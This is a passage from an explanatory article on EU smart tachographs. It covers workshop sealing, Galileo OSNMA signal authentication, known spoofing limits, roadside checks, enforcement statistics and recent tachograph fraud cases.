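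Only approved workshops may install a tachograph. The workshop pairs the recorder with a motion sensor on the gearbox, so that the recorder accepts data only from that sensor, then seals the connection. Without the seal, a driver could detach the sensor and make the tachograph log a rest while the lorry was moving.

The satellite receiver provides a second check on movement. If the satellite position moves 80 km while the odometer reading does not change, the tachograph records a "vehicle motion conflict". The same comparison makes it harder to fake a location, because a false position that jumped from Lyon to Poznań would not match the odometer. A cheat would need to fake a route that moved at roughly the lorry's real speed.

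A workshop must inspect the tachograph at least every two years. The workshop checks for broken seals and manipulation devices, and measures the tyres because a wrong tyre circumference distorts the recorded speed and distance. Manufacturers used to certify the tamper-evident seals themselves, but since March 2022 workshops have had to fit independently certified seals on smart tachographs.

Workshops are a weak point, because a dishonest one can miscalibrate a tachograph and reseal it. EU law limits workshop cards, which give access to the calibration functions, to one year. Member states must audit each workshop's procedures every two years, but need not visit to do so. They must also carry out surprise technical audits on at least 10% of workshops a year. At that minimum, a workshop can expect one about once a decade. Member states must also prevent conflicts of interest, which is difficult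 when the haulier pays the workshop.

### A satellite signal with a delayed key

The certified recorder could still store a false position if it received a false satellite signal. Version 2 therefore uses Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), a free service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. OSNMA adds a tag, a short keyed hash, to the orbit and clock data that Galileo satellites broadcast, so that a receiver can check that the data came from Galileo.

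An ordinary keyed hash would not work well here. Every receiver would need the secret key, and anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge data for all the others. A full signature on every message would take up too much of a slow signal. OSNMA instead keeps each key secret until it has broadcast the tags made with it. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The operator picks a random key *K*ₘ and hashes it repeatedly, so that *K*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*K*ᵢ), until it reaches *K*₀. It signs *K*₀, and receivers check the signature with a public key.
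2. In period *i*, a satellite broadcasts data *d*ᵢ with the tag *t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ), where MAC is the keyed hash.
3. After that period, the satellite broadcasts *K*ᵢ.
4. The receiver confirms that H(*K*ᵢ) equals the previous key, then recomputes the tag. If it matches, the data are authentic.

Once *K*ᵢ is public, anybody can make a valid tag for period *i*, but a receiver rejects tags that arrive after the key's release. Nobody can work out the next key from *K*ᵢ, because that would mean reversing the hash. The receiver therefore needs a reliable clock but no secret. IALA's *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from the international body for marine navigation aids, gives the required clock accuracy as five minutes or better.

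Authentication defeats a forger who invents navigation data. CNIG's *OSNMA for timing and autonomous applications*, a set of slides on a jamming and spoofing test in Norway, shows that authentication failed, as intended, while the testers broadcast a false time. The test did not include shifting a lorry's apparent position, which an attacker can do without changing any data.

A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If an attacker rebroadcasts a genuine signal one microsecond late, the measured distance to that satellite grows by 300 metres, but the signal's authentication tag remains valid. An attacker could also relay signals from an antenna in Poland to a lorry in France, and the lorry's receiver would calculate a position in Poland. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition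 Document (SDD)* (2025) therefore lists the navigation data as authenticated, but not the distance measurement. The EU plans further services to authenticate the signals themselves.

Such an attack is still difficult. In *Galileo OSNMA*, Fernandez Hernandez (2025) argues that the tags make the signal unpredictable and so harder to replay, and that fooling a receiver that makes additional checks is very complicated. The attacker would also have to keep the false route consistent with the lorry's motion sensor. But the proposed standard for cloud servers gave a satellite signal with proof of origin a trust rating of "high". That seems generous, because a server that never moves has no motion sensor to contradict the signal.

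OSNMA does not stop jamming either, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA Info Note* notes. A driver with a jammer could prevent the tachograph from getting a position. If the receiver recognises the attack, the tachograph records an anomaly, which gives an inspector a reason to investigate.

### Positions "assumed as authenticated"

Version 2 became compulsory in new vehicles about two years before OSNMA was ready. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) therefore allowed transitional tachographs that could not use the live service. These tachographs treat every valid satellite position as authentic and store it with a flag meaning it "has been assumed as authenticated". The rest of the record carries a genuine signature, but the flag does not show that anyone checked the satellite signal.

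Manufacturers could supply transitional units for newly registered vehicles until five months after OSNMA went live. According to DVSA's *Approved tachograph centre special notice 03-25* (2025), this period ended on 24 December 2025 in Britain, which uses the same tachographs, so OSNMA must have gone live in late July 2025. That was less than a month before the last deadline for heavy vehicles, and many hauliers presumably had transitional units by then.

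A workshop can add OSNMA through a software update. The 2023 regulation did not require this update, though the Commission reserved the option to require it later. An inspector who relies on the flag should first check which software the tachograph runs.

### From a passing lorry to the company's files

An inspector in northern France can query a passing Polish lorry's tachograph by short-range radio without stopping the lorry. The reply covers about 25 items, including recent power cuts, sensor faults, driving without a valid card and the dates of the last two calibrations. It contains no coordinates, but a version 2 tachograph includes the time of its last authenticated position. If that position is six hours old and the lorry is moving at 80 km/h, the driver may be using a jammer, or the antenna may be broken.

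The reply only helps the inspector decide which lorries to stop. The regulation forbids automatic fines, and the authorities must delete the data within three hours unless the data indicate manipulation or misuse. The ban on automatic fines protects drivers from penalties based on a faulty sensor, but it also means detection still depends on having enough officers at the roadside.

The inspector stops the lorry, inserts a control card and downloads the signed data. The driver has to be able to account for that day and the previous 56, twice as many as before the end of 2024. Suppose the week's record looks like this:

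| Day | Entry | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Border crossing, Germany to France | Strasbourg |
| Monday | Unloading | Lyon |
| Tuesday | Loading, then unloading | Lyon, Dijon |
| Wednesday | Loading, then unloading | Dijon, Paris |
| Thursday | Loading, then unloading | Paris, Lille |
| Friday | Loading | Lille |

The lorry has made three domestic trips and has not left France, so a fourth would break the limit. The tachograph does not record where Friday's load is going. A trip to Rouen would be illegal, but a trip to Germany would be an ordinary international delivery. The inspector has to find the destination in the consignment note, the document that travels with the goods.

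If the driver never reported Wednesday's loading and unloading, the positions at the start and end of the day would still show that the lorry went from Dijon to Paris, but the haulier could claim that it travelled empty. Disproving this would take evidence from outside the lorry, such as the customer's delivery records.

Outside evidence is also the best defence against a false location. If a French motorway operator charged the lorry a toll while the signed record placed it in Poland, one of the two records must be wrong. The toll record is valuable to the inspector because the operator has no stake in the cabotage rules. A fuel receipt is weaker evidence because the driver could have given the fuel card to somebody else. Neither check covers a lorry that avoids toll roads and pays cash for fuel.

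If the inspector suspects tampering, an approved workshop can test the tachograph. The inspector may also break a seal to look behind it, but must leave a written statement giving the seal's number and the time, so the next inspector does not mistake the broken seal for fraud.

Hauliers must download each driver's card at least every 28 days and keep the data for at least a year. Inspectors can later visit the company's office and compare many drivers' records with one another and with invoices, which is hard to do at the roadside.

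A ruling by the EU's highest court used to prevent a state from fining a driver for a tachograph offence committed in another country. A German officer who discovered that someone had falsified a record in Poland could only inform the authorities of the haulier's home state. The EU amended the law on this point in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods*. The amendment raises the expected penalty for cheating abroad, *pF* in the inequality *G* > *C* + *pF*, even if inspectors detect no more of it.

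### How often inspectors find manipulation

The EU sets a quota for checks. Each member state must cover at least 3% of the days that drivers work, with at least 30% of the checked days at the roadside and at least 50% at company premises. The European Commission's report for 2021 and 2022, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) reproduces, gives these results:

| | 2021–2022 |
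|---|---|
| Working days checked | 111.7 million (4.7% of the total) |
| Vehicles checked at the roadside | 3,564,138 |
| Companies checked | 84,128 |
| Offences found | About 3.03 million |
| Offences per 100 days checked at the roadside | 2.11 |
| Offences per 100 days checked at company premises | 3.81 |

Offences involving the recording equipment made up 12% of the total, up from 9% in the previous two years. That is very roughly 360,000 offences, or about three for every thousand working days checked. Equipment offences listed by CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants range from missing an inspection to using a device that alters the record. The 12% does not separate them, so it is not a rate of tampering.

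Even a separate count of tampering would be hard to interpret. Inspectors choose whom to check partly by risk, so the sampling arithmetic for the chips in Johor, which assumes random selection, does not apply. The count would also leave out any tampering that inspectors missed. The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026) reports that Belgian checks on lorries and buses fell from 29,190 in 2015 to 20,456 in 2025, while the offences found rose by 75% to 6,760. That could be because drivers became less honest or because inspectors got better at choosing which vehicles to stop.

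*Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from the European traffic police network ROADPOL, reports that 26.93% of the lorries checked in one control week had a violation. This figure covers violations of every kind, not only tachograph manipulation.

The EU figures also predate version 2, so they cannot show whether it reduced cheating. Enforcement capacity fell between the two reporting periods they cover, with the number of officers trained to analyse digital records dropping from 20,058 to 17,081 and the number of devices for doing so from 13,031 to 8,336.

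Recent cases show that some cheats still avoid the signed record instead of attacking its cryptography. In October 2026, inspectors in The Hague caught a driver using another person's card (Transport Online, *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag*, 2026). The signature on such a record is valid, but it shows which card was in the slot, not who was driving. In November, Danish police fined a driver about €14,500 after finding an illegal tachograph and 16 trips without a card (Transport Online, *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro*, 2026). Later that month, Spain's Guardia Civil arrested two drivers on suspicion of falsifying records (The Leader, *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena*, 2026).

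### How the EU changed the device

The European Commission (2011) identified four ways in which the older digital system was open to fraud, and the EU has since responded to each.

| Weakness in 2011 | Response |
|---|---|
| Seals that did not reliably reveal manipulation | Independently certified seals |
| Vulnerable encryption | New cryptography in smart tachographs |
| Misuse of driver cards | Linked national registers to stop drivers from holding two cards |
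| Fraudulent or negligent workshops | Surprise audits and one-year workshop cards |

The registers prevent a driver from obtaining a second card under the same name, but not from borrowing a colleague's. Before smart tachographs became compulsory in 2019, according to the European Parliament, the Commission found that manipulation made up a growing share of offences detected at the roadside and cited this as a reason to introduce the new device quickly.

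Version 2 has already needed security repairs. *Mandatory security software updates*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists models on which workshops must replace vulnerable software. According to HGV Ireland's *Commission confirms Smart Tachograph Version 2 mandatory software update*, the 2026 updates affect certain versions of VDO's DTCO 4.1 and Stoneridge's SE5000-8.1. Lorries already on the road have until their next periodic inspection to get the update, so a vulnerable tachograph could stay in use for almost two years.

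Hauliers and manufacturers disagree about who should pay for mandatory tachograph security updates. One manufacturer requires a paid voucher for the new software, while transport organisations say manufacturers should pay to fix any flaws that emerge after approval (trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*). Charging for the update gives hauliers a reason to put it off until the inspection is due.
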